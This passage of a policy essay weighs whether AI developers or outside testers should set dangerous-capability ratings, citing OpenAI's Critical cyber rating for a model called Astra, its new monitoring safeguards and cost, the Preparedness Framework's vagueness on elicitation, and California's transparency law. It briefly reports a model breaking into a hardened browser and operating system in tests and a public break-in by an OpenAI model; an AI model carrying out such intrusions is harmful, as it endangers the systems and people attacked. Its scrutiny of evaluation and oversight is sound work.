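Developers have a good case for setting the level themselves because they have inside knowledge and computing power, and the results for Astra support it. In OpenAI's tests, the model broke into the official release of a browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, working offline, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets differed, so the comparison is loose, but an outside tester working alone would have had weaker evidence for the Critical rating. Fixed numbers would also soon be out of date.

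OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra was also unwelcome to the company, because it required added safeguards. Constantin reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computation. If OpenAI had cared only about a cheap release, it could have tested less.

The rating is weaker evidence of impartiality than it first appears. OpenAI reached it weeks after a public break-in by one of its models, when a low score would have been hard to defend. High hacking scores also attract customers, and OpenAI launched a product called GPT-6 Cyber in November. Developers can't advertise a model's skill with pathogens in the same way, so their interest in low scores is probably strongest in biology. Astra came out below Critical there, on tests whose warning levels OpenAI calls preliminary.

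Critics object that developers can interpret their promises as they like. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 text clearer than its predecessor but underspecified. It complains that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to elicitation. OpenAI could spend an afternoon or three months on scaffolds and, either way, say that it had used the best ones available.

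Outsiders also struggle to learn who does these assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for them in July. OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and it also decides when to release the model.

Developers could keep control of the methods but give up some control over the conclusions by publishing how much effort went into each low score and letting an outside team try to get a higher one. OpenAI did part of this when it had SecureBio test the helpful-only version, but it did not publish how many hours its own staff had spent.

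California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties for violations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet this law and the EU Code, and said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. A prosecutor could probably show that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "incorporate this uncertainty". A developer that worries about penalties therefore has a reason to keep its promises on elicitation vague.
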